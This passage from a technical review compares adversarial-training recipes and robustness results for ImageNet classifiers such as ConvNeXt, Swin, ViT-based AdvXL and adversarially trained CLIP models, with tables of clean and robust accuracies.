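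The stem's benefit under l1 and l2 attacks also shrinks as models get larger. After 50 epochs, the stem raised ConvNeXt's accuracy under l2 attacks by 9.7 points in the T size, 7.0 in S and 1.5 in B. In the two larger ViTs, it lowered accuracy under l1 attacks by one to two points.

Which architecture is better depends on the attack. After 250 epochs, ConvNeXt-B led ViT-B by 1.5 points under l-infinity attacks, but ViT-B led by 7.2 points under l2 attacks and 8.7 under l1 attacks. Someone who can't predict which norm an attacker will use might well choose the ViT.

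### Moving to a larger radius

Singh and colleagues also used a warm start for a radius of 8/255. They took networks that were already robust at 4/255 and trained them at the larger radius for 25 more epochs, with a tenth of the usual peak learning rate. The earlier networks in the table trained at 8/255 from the beginning.

| Network | Training at 8/255 | Clean | Robust at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
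| ResNet-50 (Salman) | From scratch | 54.9% | 19.7% |
| XCiT-S12 (Debenedetti) | From scratch | 63.5% | 25.0% |
| XCiT-L12 (Debenedetti) | From scratch | 69.2% | 28.7% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 25 epochs | 67.5% | 28.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 25 epochs | 68.6% | 29.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 25 epochs | 71.7% | 33.2% |

ConvNeXt-T outperformed XCiT-L12 with less than a third of the parameters. The last training stage is short, but ConvNeXt-T had already trained adversarially for 300 epochs. ConvNeXt-B makes better use of training compute, since it started from the 50-epoch network.

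Much of the robustness at 8/255 was present before the fine-tuning. The ConvNeXt-B from the 250-epoch run had 30.4% accuracy at 8/255 without training at that radius, more than XCiT-L12. Fine-tuning the 50-epoch version gave 33.2% and lowered its clean accuracy from 75.3% to 71.7%.

The networks fine-tuned to 8/255 also adapted to other datasets in 20 epochs. On Flowers-102, ConvNeXt-T reached 50.9% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 47.9% for XCiT-S12, though XCiT-S12 had 2.4 points higher clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt-T and XCiT-S12 had almost the same robust accuracy, 56.0% and 56.1%, but ConvNeXt-T had higher clean accuracy, 92.7% compared with 90.1%.

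## Three-hundred-epoch training of Swin and ConvNeXt

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), who came within half a point of the ConvNeXt-B record, used a longer and simpler recipe. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, they trained Swin-B from random weights for 300 epochs with three attack steps. Swin-B reached 56.2% robust accuracy, and the larger Swin-L reached 59.6%. The Swin-B run used eight times as many adversarial training passes as the 50-epoch runs of Singh and colleagues, but the extra passes gained little at that model size.

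The runs are part of ARES-Bench, a comparison of 55 ImageNet models by researchers from Tsinghua University, Alibaba and several other institutions. The researchers adversarially trained twelve of the models themselves: four ResNets, three ConvNeXts, three Swins and two ViTs.

### The recipe

| Setting | Swin, ViT and ConvNeXt | ResNets |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 300 from random weights | 95 |
| Optimiser | AdamW | SGD with momentum |
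| Peak learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.2 |
| Schedule | 5 epochs of warm-up, cosine decay | 5 epochs of warm-up, tenfold cut every 30 epochs |
| Attack | PGD-3 at 4/255 | Same |
| Augmentation | Colour jitter, RandAugment, MixUp, Random Erasing | Same |
| Label smoothing | 0.1 | Same |
| Weight decay | None | None |
| Batch size | 512 | 512 |

Each attack step is two thirds of the radius, or about 2.7/255. Three steps add up to 8/255, enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other.

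The final network uses a running average of the weights instead of the last ones:

$$\tilde{w}_t=\beta\,\tilde{w}_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,w_t$$

With β = 0.9998, the average reaches back over roughly the last 5,000 updates, which is two epochs at this batch size.

ConvNeXt trained successfully with these settings, although Debenedetti et al. and Singh et al. had both seen it fail when trained from random weights with heavy augmentation. The listed augmentations don't include CutMix. Leaving it out may have made the first epochs easier, but nobody has tested this.

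### What each choice added

Liu and colleagues added the options one at a time to a Swin-S, which has about 50 million parameters. They ran AutoAttack on 1,000 images, so each image accounts for 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

| Swin-S | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None of the options below | 73.9% | 48.7% |
| + RandAugment | 74.5% | 49.7% |
| + MixUp | 76.4% | 54.9% |
| + label smoothing | 76.9% | 55.4% |
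| + weight averaging | 76.6% | 55.6% |

MixUp accounts for 5.2 of the 6.9 points, and the other three effects are small enough to be noise. This is better evidence for heavy augmentation than the results of Rebuffi and colleagues, who did no run without it. MixUp added only 0.6 points on average to the tiny XCiT-N12. The larger gain on Swin-S, which has about 17 times as many parameters and was trained on the full dataset, fits the idea that a network needs spare capacity to benefit from blended images.

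Before weight averaging, the network's robust accuracy fell from 55.4% with no weight decay to 54.7% at 0.01, 54.4% at 0.05 and 53.7% at 0.1. Liu and colleagues think that the augmentation already prevents overfitting, so further regularisation only limits what the network can learn. Debenedetti and colleagues had found that a weight decay of 0.5 worked best, but they used light augmentation.

A Swin-B pretrained on clean ImageNet-21k images reached 57.4%, compared with 57.3% from random weights. The pretrained network was already competitive after 100 epochs, so the clean weights mainly saved time. Its clean accuracy fell at first and never fully recovered, which suggests that it lost part of what it had learned.

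Other kinds of pretraining didn't help. SimMIM, which trains a network to fill in hidden parts of images, gave 55.9% robust accuracy and didn't speed up training. Starting a ViT-B from the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, lowered robust accuracy from 49.7% to 42.8%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network had to relearn its features when it was no longer trained to match captions.

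### The trained networks

The clean accuracies below are for all 50,000 validation images. The last column gives the scores on RobustBench, which lists the four largest networks.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | AutoAttack, 1,000 images | AutoAttack, leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 22 million | 70.2% | 43.7% | – |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 73.4% | 49.7% | – |
| ConvNeXt-S | 50 million | 76.1% | 54.3% | – |
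| Swin-S | 50 million | 75.8% | 55.6% | – |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 million | 77.1% | 56.8% | 55.8% |
| Swin-B | 88 million | 76.8% | 57.3% | 56.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 78.1% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Swin-L | 197 million | 78.7% | 62.3% | 59.6% |

The group's own 1,000 images were easier, by one to nearly three points. Only the leaderboard scores are comparable with those of other teams.

Liu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training works much better on transformers than on convolutional networks, and credit Swin's combination of stages and self-attention. Their results only weakly support this. Swin-B beats ConvNeXt-B by about 20 images out of 5,000 on the leaderboard, and ViT-B, which has attention in every block, does worse than ConvNeXt-S, which has far fewer parameters. Elsewhere in the paper they argue, more convincingly, that features shared by Swin and ConvNeXt, such as patches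 and fewer activation and normalisation layers, matter more than attention.

The high scores don't seem to come from gradient masking. Moving from 100-step PGD to AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 1.6 points for both L networks and 2.9 for Swin-B, compared with 7.5 for the XCiT-L12 of Debenedetti and colleagues. FGSM also lowered XCiT-L12's accuracy slightly more than PGD did, which Athalye and colleagues list as a warning sign of gradient masking.

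### Robustness curves

A score at 4/255 doesn't show how accurate a network is at other radii, so Liu and colleagues plot accuracy against radius. For each image, they use a binary search to find the smallest radius at which the attack succeeds. If that radius is 5/255, the image counts as correct at 4/255 and as an error at 6/255.

The robustness ranking of normally trained networks depends on the perturbation radius. Swin-B and XCiT-L start with high clean accuracy but lose it quickly as the radius grows, while ViT is the most robust to larger perturbations. Earlier studies disagreed on whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to the studies' use of different radii.

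The ranking of adversarially trained architectures is more consistent and mostly holds at every radius. The main exception is the ResNet-152 with denoising blocks, which Xie and colleagues trained at 16/255. It scored 41.0% at 4/255, compared with 46.7% for a plain ResNet-152 trained at that radius, but was ahead at 8/255. The curves from the Swin-S ablation run almost parallel, so MixUp's benefit isn't specific to 4/255.

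The benchmark also includes l2 attacks, under which Swin-B kept 72.6% accuracy. This was a mild test because the radius was 0.5, a quarter of the one Singh and colleagues used.

### Unusual images

Adversarial training made Swin-B worse at recognising many unperturbed but unusual photographs. Accuracy fell from 25.5% to 15.5% on ObjectNet, which shows objects from odd angles and against unexpected backgrounds, and from 35.8% to 13.1% on ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassifies. But accuracy rose from 32.4% to 39.3% on sketches and from 46.6% to 53.5% on ImageNet-R, which contains art and cartoons.

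Liu and colleagues blurred each photograph, then gradually restored the fine detail until the network classified the image correctly. The adversarially trained Swin-B needed less detail than the ordinary one, so it seems to rely more on coarse shapes. This may explain why adversarial training helps more with sketches and cartoons, which preserve shapes but lose texture, than with objects seen from unfamiliar angles, where coarse shapes are less useful.

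### The Swin-B in EasyRobust

Another adversarially trained Swin-B scored almost nine points lower. Alibaba released it in September 2022 with EasyRobust, its open-source library for robust image recognition, and described its score of 47.4% as the state of the art. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, reproduces the library's list of models. The next table compares these models with the ARES-Bench networks, whose robust accuracies were measured on the easier 1,000 images.

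| Network | EasyRobust, clean | EasyRobust, robust | ARES-Bench, clean | ARES-Bench, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.1% | 34.9% | 66.1% | 34.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 69.5% | 41.0% | 70.4% | 42.2% |
| ViT-S | 66.4% | 39.2% | 70.2% | 43.7% |
| ViT-B | 70.6% | 43.0% | 73.4% | 49.7% |
| Swin-S | 73.4% | 46.8% | 75.8% | 55.6% |
| Swin-B | 75.1% | 47.4% | 76.8% | 57.3% |

The evaluation can't explain the gap, because EasyRobust's list gives 35.0% for an older ResNet-50 from MIT, the same as the leaderboard's score for the network of Salman and colleagues. A fault in the training code is also unlikely, because the two projects' results for ResNets agree. The projects probably share some code, since three of the ARES-Bench researchers worked at Alibaba and a copy of EasyRobust on OpenI, a Chinese code-sharing platform, includes instructions to download it from the ARES repository.

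That leaves the training settings, but a complete list of differences isn't possible. For its own ResNet-50, EasyRobust provides the settings and the training log, while for Swin-B it provides only the weights. The candidates are the items in the ARES-Bench recipe, and experiments have measured most of them:

- **Augmentation.** Leaving out MixUp and RandAugment cost Swin-S 6.2 points.
- **Length.** Training for 50 epochs instead of 300 cost ConvNeXt-T about two points when it started from clean weights. From random weights, the loss could be larger.
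- **Attack steps.** Each step fewer cost the ConvNeXts of Singh and colleagues about a point at most.
- **Weight decay.** A value of 0.05, the usual one for Swin, cost Swin-S one point.
- **Label smoothing, weight averaging and ImageNet-21k starting weights.** None of these changed the result by more than half a point.

Missing augmentation is the most likely main cause. Without any of the added options, the ARES-Bench Swin-S had 73.9% clean accuracy and 48.7% robust accuracy. EasyRobust's Swin-S had 73.4% and 46.8%, and the easier test images could account for most of the difference in robustness. However, a much shorter run with heavy augmentation might have reached similar accuracy. The ResNet results are consistent with either explanation, since ARES-Bench trained those models for only 95 epochs and small ResNets may gain little from heavy augmentation.

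### What the extra passes bought

The table lists the number of training passes for the main recipes, excluding the clean training that preceded Singh and colleagues' runs. Robust accuracies are leaderboard scores where available, so the 250-epoch ConvNeXt-B is listed at 56.1% instead of the 56.3% that Singh and colleagues measured.

| Network and team | Parameters | Starting weights | Epochs | Attack steps | Training passes | Robust |
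|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Wong and colleagues | 26 million | Random | 15 | 1 | 30 | 26% |
| ResNet-50, Salman and colleagues | 26 million | Random | 90 | 3 | 360 | 35.0% |
| XCiT-S12, Debenedetti and colleagues | 26 million | Random | 110 | 1 | 220 | 41.8% |
| XCiT-L12, Debenedetti and colleagues | 104 million | Random | 110 | 2 | 330 | 47.6% |
| ViT-B/16, Rebuffi and colleagues | 86 million | Random | 300 | 2 | 900 | 53.5% |
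| ConvNeXt-B, patch stem, Singh and colleagues | 89 million | Clean | 50 | 2 | 150 | 54.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem, Singh and colleagues | 89 million | Clean | 50 | 2 | 150 | 54.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem, Singh and colleagues | 89 million | Clean | 250 | 3 | 1,000 | 56.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B, Liu and colleagues | 89 million | Random | 300 | 3 | 1,200 | 55.8% |
| Swin-B, Liu and colleagues | 88 million | Random | 300 | 3 | 1,200 | 56.2% |

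The two ConvNeXt-B networks with patch stems are the most closely matched pair. The one trained with eight times as many adversarial passes scored 1.5 points higher, a difference of about 75 images out of 5,000. If the downloaded clean weights took 300 epochs to train, the other network's total rises to 450 passes, still well under half of 1,200.

The longer run did not help ViT-B. The ARES-Bench version scored 49.7% after 1,200 passes, even on the easier images, while Rebuffi and colleagues reached 53.5% after 900. Their recipe uses a longer warm-up, a weight decay of 0.3, CutMix and batches eight times as large, and any of these might suit a plain ViT better. Singh and colleagues reached 50.0% with the same architecture after only 150 passes, starting from clean weights.

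Part of the ARES-Bench training compute was probably unnecessary. The third attack step accounts for 300 of the 1,200 passes, and it added almost nothing to the ConvNeXt-B of Singh and colleagues. Starting from ImageNet-21k weights would have saved more, since 100 epochs with three attack steps take 400 passes.

A larger network was a better use of computation. Going from B to L raised robust accuracy by 3.4 points for Swin and 2.7 for ConvNeXt, and slightly more than doubled the arithmetic per pass. Liu and colleagues credit ImageNet-21k weights with making larger models practical to train, so the L networks may also have needed fewer passes. A later leaderboard entry builds on their Swin-L, and *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) cites adversarial training of Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L as an early sign that larger models are worthwhile.

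## Training billion-parameter transformers on web-scale data

Until 2024, the largest networks adversarially trained on ImageNet, Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, had just under 200 million parameters. In January of that year, Wang and three colleagues at UC Santa Cruz reported adversarially training a vision transformer with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned images from the web. Its accuracy was 83.9% on clean images and 71.0% under AutoAttack, the latter 11.4 points higher than Swin-L's.

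The AdvXL recipe reduces the compute needed to adversarially train a billion-parameter transformer on web-scale data by using small images and a weak attack for most of the training. Web images have no class labels, so the network learns from their captions.

### Small images first

AdvXL trains in two main stages. The long first stage, pretraining, usually uses 112-pixel images perturbed with a single attack step of 4/255. A much shorter fine-tuning stage on ImageNet then uses 224-pixel images and PGD-3, also with steps of 4/255.

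A ViT-B/16 divides a 112-pixel image into 7 × 7 = 49 tokens, a quarter of the usual 196, so each pass takes about a quarter of the computation. A single attack step also requires only two passes per image, instead of the four required for PGD-3. Pretraining therefore takes about one eighth as much computation per image as fine-tuning.

In the team's tests on ImageNet-1K, pretraining lasted 200 epochs and fine-tuning 20. The 200 cheap epochs cost about as much as 25 full-price ones, so the whole run cost about 45 full-price epochs instead of 220. (The team's scaling results list 30 epochs of fine-tuning for a run with the same accuracies, which would raise the total to 55.)

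When trained on ImageNet alone, AdvXL saves computation but does not set robustness records. Its training took as much compute as 45 full epochs, equivalent to 180 training passes, a fifth of the 900 that Rebuffi and colleagues used for their ViT-B/16. The resulting network was less robust, keeping 52.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD, while theirs kept 56.2% under 40 steps.

### What the savings cost

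Wang's team compared three ways of reducing the number of tokens in pretraining. Random masking drops patches at random, block masking keeps one large block of neighbouring patches, and resizing shrinks the whole image. The team then fine-tuned every ViT-B/16 in the table in the same way at full size.

| Images in pretraining | Pretraining compute | Clean | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size, 224 pixels | 100% | 75.5% | 54.5% |
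| Resized to 160 pixels | 50% | 74.7% | 53.9% |
| Block masking, half kept | 50% | 72.3% | 52.0% |
| Random masking, half kept | 50% | 72.0% | 51.9% |
| Resized to 112 pixels | 25% | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Block masking, a quarter kept | 25% | 70.6% | 49.3% |
| Random masking, a quarter kept | 25% | 67.3% | 46.5% |
| Resized to 96 pixels | 18% | 70.0% | 49.9% |

Resizing images to 112 pixels lowered robust accuracy by only 2.0 points and beat both kinds of masking, even when masking used twice as much computation. According to the team, this is because a shrunken image loses fine detail but still shows the whole scene.

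The number of attack steps in pretraining made almost no difference to robust accuracy, which was 52.5% with one step, 52.6% with two and 52.5% with three, but clean accuracy fell from 73.0% to 71.8%. In fine-tuning, a second step raised robust accuracy from 50.6% to 52.3%, and a third raised it by another 0.2 points. Singh and colleagues had found a similarly small benefit from a third step for ConvNeXt-B.

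Without fine-tuning, the network pretrained at 112 pixels had 68.5% clean accuracy and 39.3% robust accuracy. Fine-tuning raised robust accuracy by 13.2 points. Fine-tuning with a single attack step already gave 50.6% robust accuracy, so the larger images and extra epochs account for about 11 of those points and the stronger attack for the rest. Spending the same computation on more pretraining gave much worse results.

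AdvXL's single-step pretraining worked on the same architecture where Rebuffi and colleagues' failed, possibly because AdvXL used smaller images, which weaken the attack. However, the AdvXL team tested these variants only with PGD, not AutoAttack.

### Captions in place of labels

The team used three datasets larger than ImageNet-1K. ImageNet-21K has about 13 million labelled images. LAION-400M has 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web, and DataComp-1B has about 1.3 billion such pairs, selected from a pool of 12.8 billion.

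AdvXL learns from captions with a method based on OpenAI's CLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder to produce similar vectors for an image and its caption. Wang's team froze the weights of a text encoder already trained this way, then trained a new image encoder to match perturbed images with the right captions.

For a batch of *n* pairs, with *u<sub>i</sub>* as the vector of image *i* and *v<sub>i</sub>* as the vector of its caption, both scaled to length one, Wang's team used this contrastive loss:

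$$L=-\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot u_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(v_i\cdot u_j/\tau)}+\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(u_i\cdot v_j/\tau)}\right)$$

The first fraction is the probability of picking the right image for caption *i* from all the images in the batch. The second is the probability of picking the right caption for image *i*. The learned constant τ controls how sharply these probabilities respond to differences in similarity.

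Suppose a batch has two pairs and τ is 0.05. A photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with the caption of a car. Dividing by τ gives 6 and 4, so the probability of the right caption is *e*<sup>6</sup>/(*e*<sup>6</sup> + *e*<sup>4</sup>), or 88%. If an attack changes the similarities to 0.22 and 0.26, the probability falls to 31%, and this part of the loss rises from 0.13 to 1.17. Training adjusts the image encoder to increase the perturbed photograph's similarity with its own caption relative to the other caption.

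The captions act as an open-ended set of classes, so the network can learn about objects and relationships that ImageNet's 1,000 labels leave out. Freezing the text encoder keeps its compute low, since neither the attack nor the weight update needs gradients through it. The encoder's size hardly affected robustness. A ViT-L trained on LAION-400M had a robust accuracy of 62.2% with the two smaller encoders and 62.3% with the largest.

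### Separating model, data and schedule

The next table shows how accuracy changed as the team used larger networks, more data and longer training. Compute is relative to the first run and includes fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K, which used 38.4 million images in every run.

| Network | Added data | Images seen in pretraining | Compute | Clean | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 256 million | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
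| ViT-L/16 | None | 256 million | 3 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | None | 256 million | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 3 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 7 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

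"Images seen" counts repeats, so 256 million images seen is 200 epochs of ImageNet-1K or about 20 of ImageNet-21K, and 5.12 billion is about four epochs of DataComp-1B.

On ImageNet-1K, replacing ViT-B with ViT-L raised robust accuracy by 2.2 points. Replacing ViT-L with ViT-H added only 0.2 points and took more than three times the computation. On ImageNet-21K with longer training, going from ViT-L to ViT-H added 2.2 points. This last comparison is slightly less controlled, because ViT-H was trained on 84-pixel images with two attack steps and ViT-L on 112-pixel images with one.

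Adding ImageNet-21K to the ViT-L's training data raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points and clean accuracy by 1.0. The total number of images processed during training, counting repeats, stayed at 256 million, but the data contained about ten times as many different images, each used about a tenth as often.

Tripling the number of images seen during training, with the same ViT-L and ImageNet-21K data, added another 2.2 points. In early experiments on ImageNet-1K alone, longer training had brought diminishing returns.

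Robust accuracy rises by 15.7 points between the first and last rows. The larger ViT-L, the added ImageNet-21K data, the longer schedule and the switch to ViT-H together account for 8.0 of those points. The other 7.7 come from moving the ViT-H from ImageNet-21K to DataComp-1B. After the move, the network trained on a hundred times as many different images and 6.5 times as many in total, counting repeats, and it learned from captions instead of labels. Nobody has measured how much each of these three changes contributed.

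Wang's team conclude that rich and varied data is crucial. The direct effect of adding data was modest, however, and its main value may be that it allows larger networks and longer training to keep improving robustness. ViT-H's tiny gain on ImageNet-1K is consistent with this. Robust accuracy was still rising in the largest run, so the limit of this approach is unknown. Eight runs are also too few to fit formal scaling laws like those fitted on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

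### Why a plain ViT

Swin and ConvNeXt led the leaderboard at the time, but AdvXL uses a plain ViT. The team compared the ViT with ConvNeXt at two scales, using the same two-stage recipe.

| Data | Network | Clean | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | ViT-B/16 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ImageNet-1K | ConvNeXt-B | 73.9% | 54.2% |
| LAION-400M added | ViT-L/16 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| LAION-400M added | ConvNeXt-L | 77.9% | 58.5% |

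ConvNeXt was 1.7 points more robust at the smaller scale, and ViT was 3.7 points more robust at the larger one. The B models are almost the same size, but ViT-L has about 300 million parameters and ConvNeXt-L only 198 million. Some of ViT's advantage at the larger scale may therefore come from its extra capacity. Network size and dataset also changed together, so the comparison can't show which reversed the order.

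The team left out Swin because they could not train it effectively on small images without changing its design. A 112-pixel image gives a grid of 28 by 28 patches, which shrinks to about 3 by 3 in the last stage, smaller than Swin's 7-by-7 attention windows. A plain ViT avoids this problem because its grid never shrinks.

### The billion-parameter network

For the final models, the team pretrained a ViT-H/14 and a still larger ViT-g/14 on 5.12 billion images from DataComp-1B at 84 pixels. After the usual fine-tuning, they added a third stage with 6.4 million images at 336 pixels. The table compares these models with earlier networks on the 5,000 RobustBench images and lists compute relative to Swin-L. The l2 and l1 radii are again 2 and 75.

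| Network | Compute | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L (Liu) | 1 | 78.9% | 59.6% | – | – |
| ConvNeXt-L, convolutional stem (Singh) | 0.3 | 77.0% | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
| Same network, tested at 320 pixels | 0.3 | 78.2% | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| ViT-H/14 (AdvXL) | 7.5 | 83.9% | 69.8% | 69.8% | 46.0% |
| ViT-g/14 (AdvXL) | 12 | 83.9% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

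The compute figure for ConvNeXt-L excludes its clean pretraining. ViT-g's clean accuracy is about one percentage point higher than an ordinarily trained ViT-B's in Rebuffi and colleagues' experiments, although ViT-g is more than ten times as large and was trained on far more data.

The paper's results table lists 304 million parameters for ViT-H/14, which is the size of a ViT-L. A standard ViT-H has about 632 million, and the compute figures support the larger number. ViT-H and ViT-g had the same schedule and patch size, so their compute should be roughly proportional to their parameter counts. ViT-H used 62% as much compute as ViT-g, and 62% of ViT-g's 1,013 million parameters is about 630 million. If the larger number is right, ViT-g had 60% more parameters than ViT-H, but its robust accuracy was only 1.2 points higher.

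AdvXL's networks were trained only against l-infinity attacks, but they also improved on the previous best l2 and l1 results by 14.2 and 12.9 points. Wang's team attribute this to the combined scale of model, data and schedule. Image size may also have helped, since the last training stage used 336-pixel images. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-L gained 9.2 points under l2 attacks and 11.6 under l1 attacks just from testing at 320 pixels instead of 224, probably because these attacks must spread the same total change over more pixels.

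Small images made the run feasible. At 84 pixels, a ViT with 14-pixel patches processes 36 tokens, compared with 576 at 336 pixels. Pretraining also used two attack steps, which take three passes, instead of PGD-3, which takes four. Each pretraining image therefore needed about a twentieth of the computation it would have needed at full size with PGD-3. Wang's team estimates that using full-size images and PGD-3 throughout would have taken about 250 times the computation of the previous record.

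Wang's team released the weights of both networks, but RobustBench does not list them.

### Robust CLIP models

AdvXL uses captions for pretraining and then turns the network into an ImageNet classifier. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) keeps the caption-matching task throughout. Its ΔCLIP model is a ViT-H/14 trained adversarially from the start on DataComp-1B, with half of the captions written by an AI model. Training again uses a frozen text encoder that was trained on clean data, and adds a second loss that rewards the model for generating the caption.

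Training had three stages:

| Stage | Image size | Attack steps | Radius | Images seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 112 pixels | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| Second | 224 pixels | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| Third | 336 pixels | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

The run took about a week on a TPU v4-512, a large cluster of Google's AI processors.

A CLIP model can classify images without training on the classes (zero-shot classification). It compares the image's vector with the vectors of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. Wang and colleagues compared ΔCLIP with TeCoA and FARE, which briefly fine-tune OpenAI's ordinary CLIP on adversarial ImageNet images. They measured robust accuracy at 4/255 on 1,000 images from each dataset, using two gradient attacks similar to those in AutoAttack.

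| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | Stanford Cars, clean | Stanford Cars, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 76.6% | 0% | 79.4% | 0% |
| TeCoA, ViT-L/14 | 74.9% | 42.5% | 37.8% | 8.5% |
| FARE, ViT-L/14 | 70.8% | 35.4% | 63.8% | 12.7% |
| ΔCLIP, ViT-H/14 | 74.8% | 60.0% | 91.7% | 88.0% |

Without fine-tuning on ImageNet's labels, ΔCLIP was about as robust there as Swin-L, though the attacks and test images differ. Its lead over the fine-tuned models is far wider on Stanford Cars, a dataset of car images. Wang and colleagues suspect that brief fine-tuning on ImageNet overfits to its images. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) similarly argues that robustness transfers less well because fine-tuning CLIP on a classification dataset departs too far from its original training. ΔCLIP is also a larger network than the others in the table, so the comparison doesn't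 isolate the effect of pretraining. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, ΔCLIP kept only 5.0% accuracy under attack, less than FARE's 11.1%.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested how ImageNet fine-tuning affects AdvXL in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They connected several image encoders to LLaVA, a model that describes images and answers questions about them. LLaVA correctly answered 21.0% of questions about text in unperturbed images with AdvXL's fine-tuned ViT-H, and 42.3% with a ViT-H that had only the adversarial web pretraining, about as many as with ordinary CLIP. It also wrote better captions under attack at 8/255 with the pretrained-only encoder, scoring 57.2 rather than 43.9 on a measure of agreement with human captions. ImageNet fine-tuning, the last stage of AdvXL, therefore seems to discard information that ImageNet classification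 doesn't need.

Malik and colleagues conclude that adversarial training on both images and text is the critical factor, and that scale alone is insufficient. Their results don't fully separate the effect of captions from that of scale, because the networks trained without captions also saw much less data. Settling the question would require an adversarial run of similar size on images alone.

### Scale without adversarial training

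The 0% for OpenAI's CLIP shows that training on 400 million images gives no protection against gradient attacks at 4/255 if none of the images are adversarial. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested whether scale helps ordinary models against milder attacks, using 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The six kinds of black-box attack included colour changes, geometric masks, blur and other corruptions, and artistic renditions, all with no limit on the size of the change.

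They measured the attack success rate, the percentage of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the attack. Considered separately, ten times more data went with a rate 3.2 points lower, and ten times more parameters with a rate 13.4 points lower. But larger models usually have more training data, so Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted both factors together:

$$\text{success rate}=137.67-0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images})-12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

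By this formula, training on a thousand times more images lowers the attack success rate by only 1.4 points, while going from a ViT-B to a ViT-H lowers it by about 11. The choice of data seems to matter more than the amount. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and had an attack success rate of 10.3%. Two SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images were almost as robust.

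These results are compatible with AdvXL's, because Zimmerli and colleagues did not test adversarially trained networks of different sizes and left gradient attacks to future work. In both studies, more data alone had a small effect. About ten times more images raised the robust accuracy of AdvXL's ViT-L by only 1.4 points. AdvXL made large gains when it combined more data with a larger network and longer adversarial training.

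Models pretrained on web-scale data without adversarial examples, then given ordinary adversarial training on ImageNet, reach much lower accuracies than AdvXL's models. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) started from DINOv3, a family of networks pretrained on clean images without labels. After adversarial training, a ViT-B/16 reached 51.6% robust accuracy and a ConvNeXt-B reached 49.4%. Singh and colleagues had reached 50.0% with a ViT-B/16 and 54.3% with a ConvNeXt-B, starting from weights trained for ordinary classification on clean images. The recipes differ, but DINOv3's far larger pretraining brought no clear advantage.

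### Synthetic images

Training images can also come from a diffusion model, which creates them by gradually removing noise. Huang and colleagues used one to produce 4 million images. Adding these to ImageNet raised robust accuracy from 49.4% to 54.3% for ConvNeXt-B and from 51.6% to 54.9% for ViT-B.

They also added a loss term that pushed the classifier's features for a perturbed image toward the diffusion model's internal features for the same image. Combined with the synthetic images, this brought the ConvNeXt-B to 56.4% and the ViT-B to 55.5%. The ConvNeXt-B result is nearly the same as the 56.3% that Singh and colleagues reached with a convolutional stem and 250 epochs.

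Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used more synthetic data and larger models in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, and reached 71.5% under AutoAttack, half a point above AdvXL's ViT-g. They found that the training loss could start to oscillate, which led to overfitting, and developed ways to reduce this.

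## Which lessons from CIFAR hold on ImageNet

Most advice on adversarial training comes from CIFAR-10, where experiments need relatively little compute. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained more than 150 networks for *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, and a Wide ResNet took them about an hour and a half on 32 TPU cores. The ImageNet experiments of Singh and colleagues took about 20,000 GPU-hours, and they still could not test each augmentation separately. ImageNet recipes therefore borrow many settings from CIFAR. Some CIFAR findings hold on ImageNet, but several depend on the small dataset or on the type of network.

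Robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 are for AutoAttack at 8/255 unless stated otherwise. Some teams add the MultiTargeted attack, which changes the result very little.

### Robust overfitting and longer training

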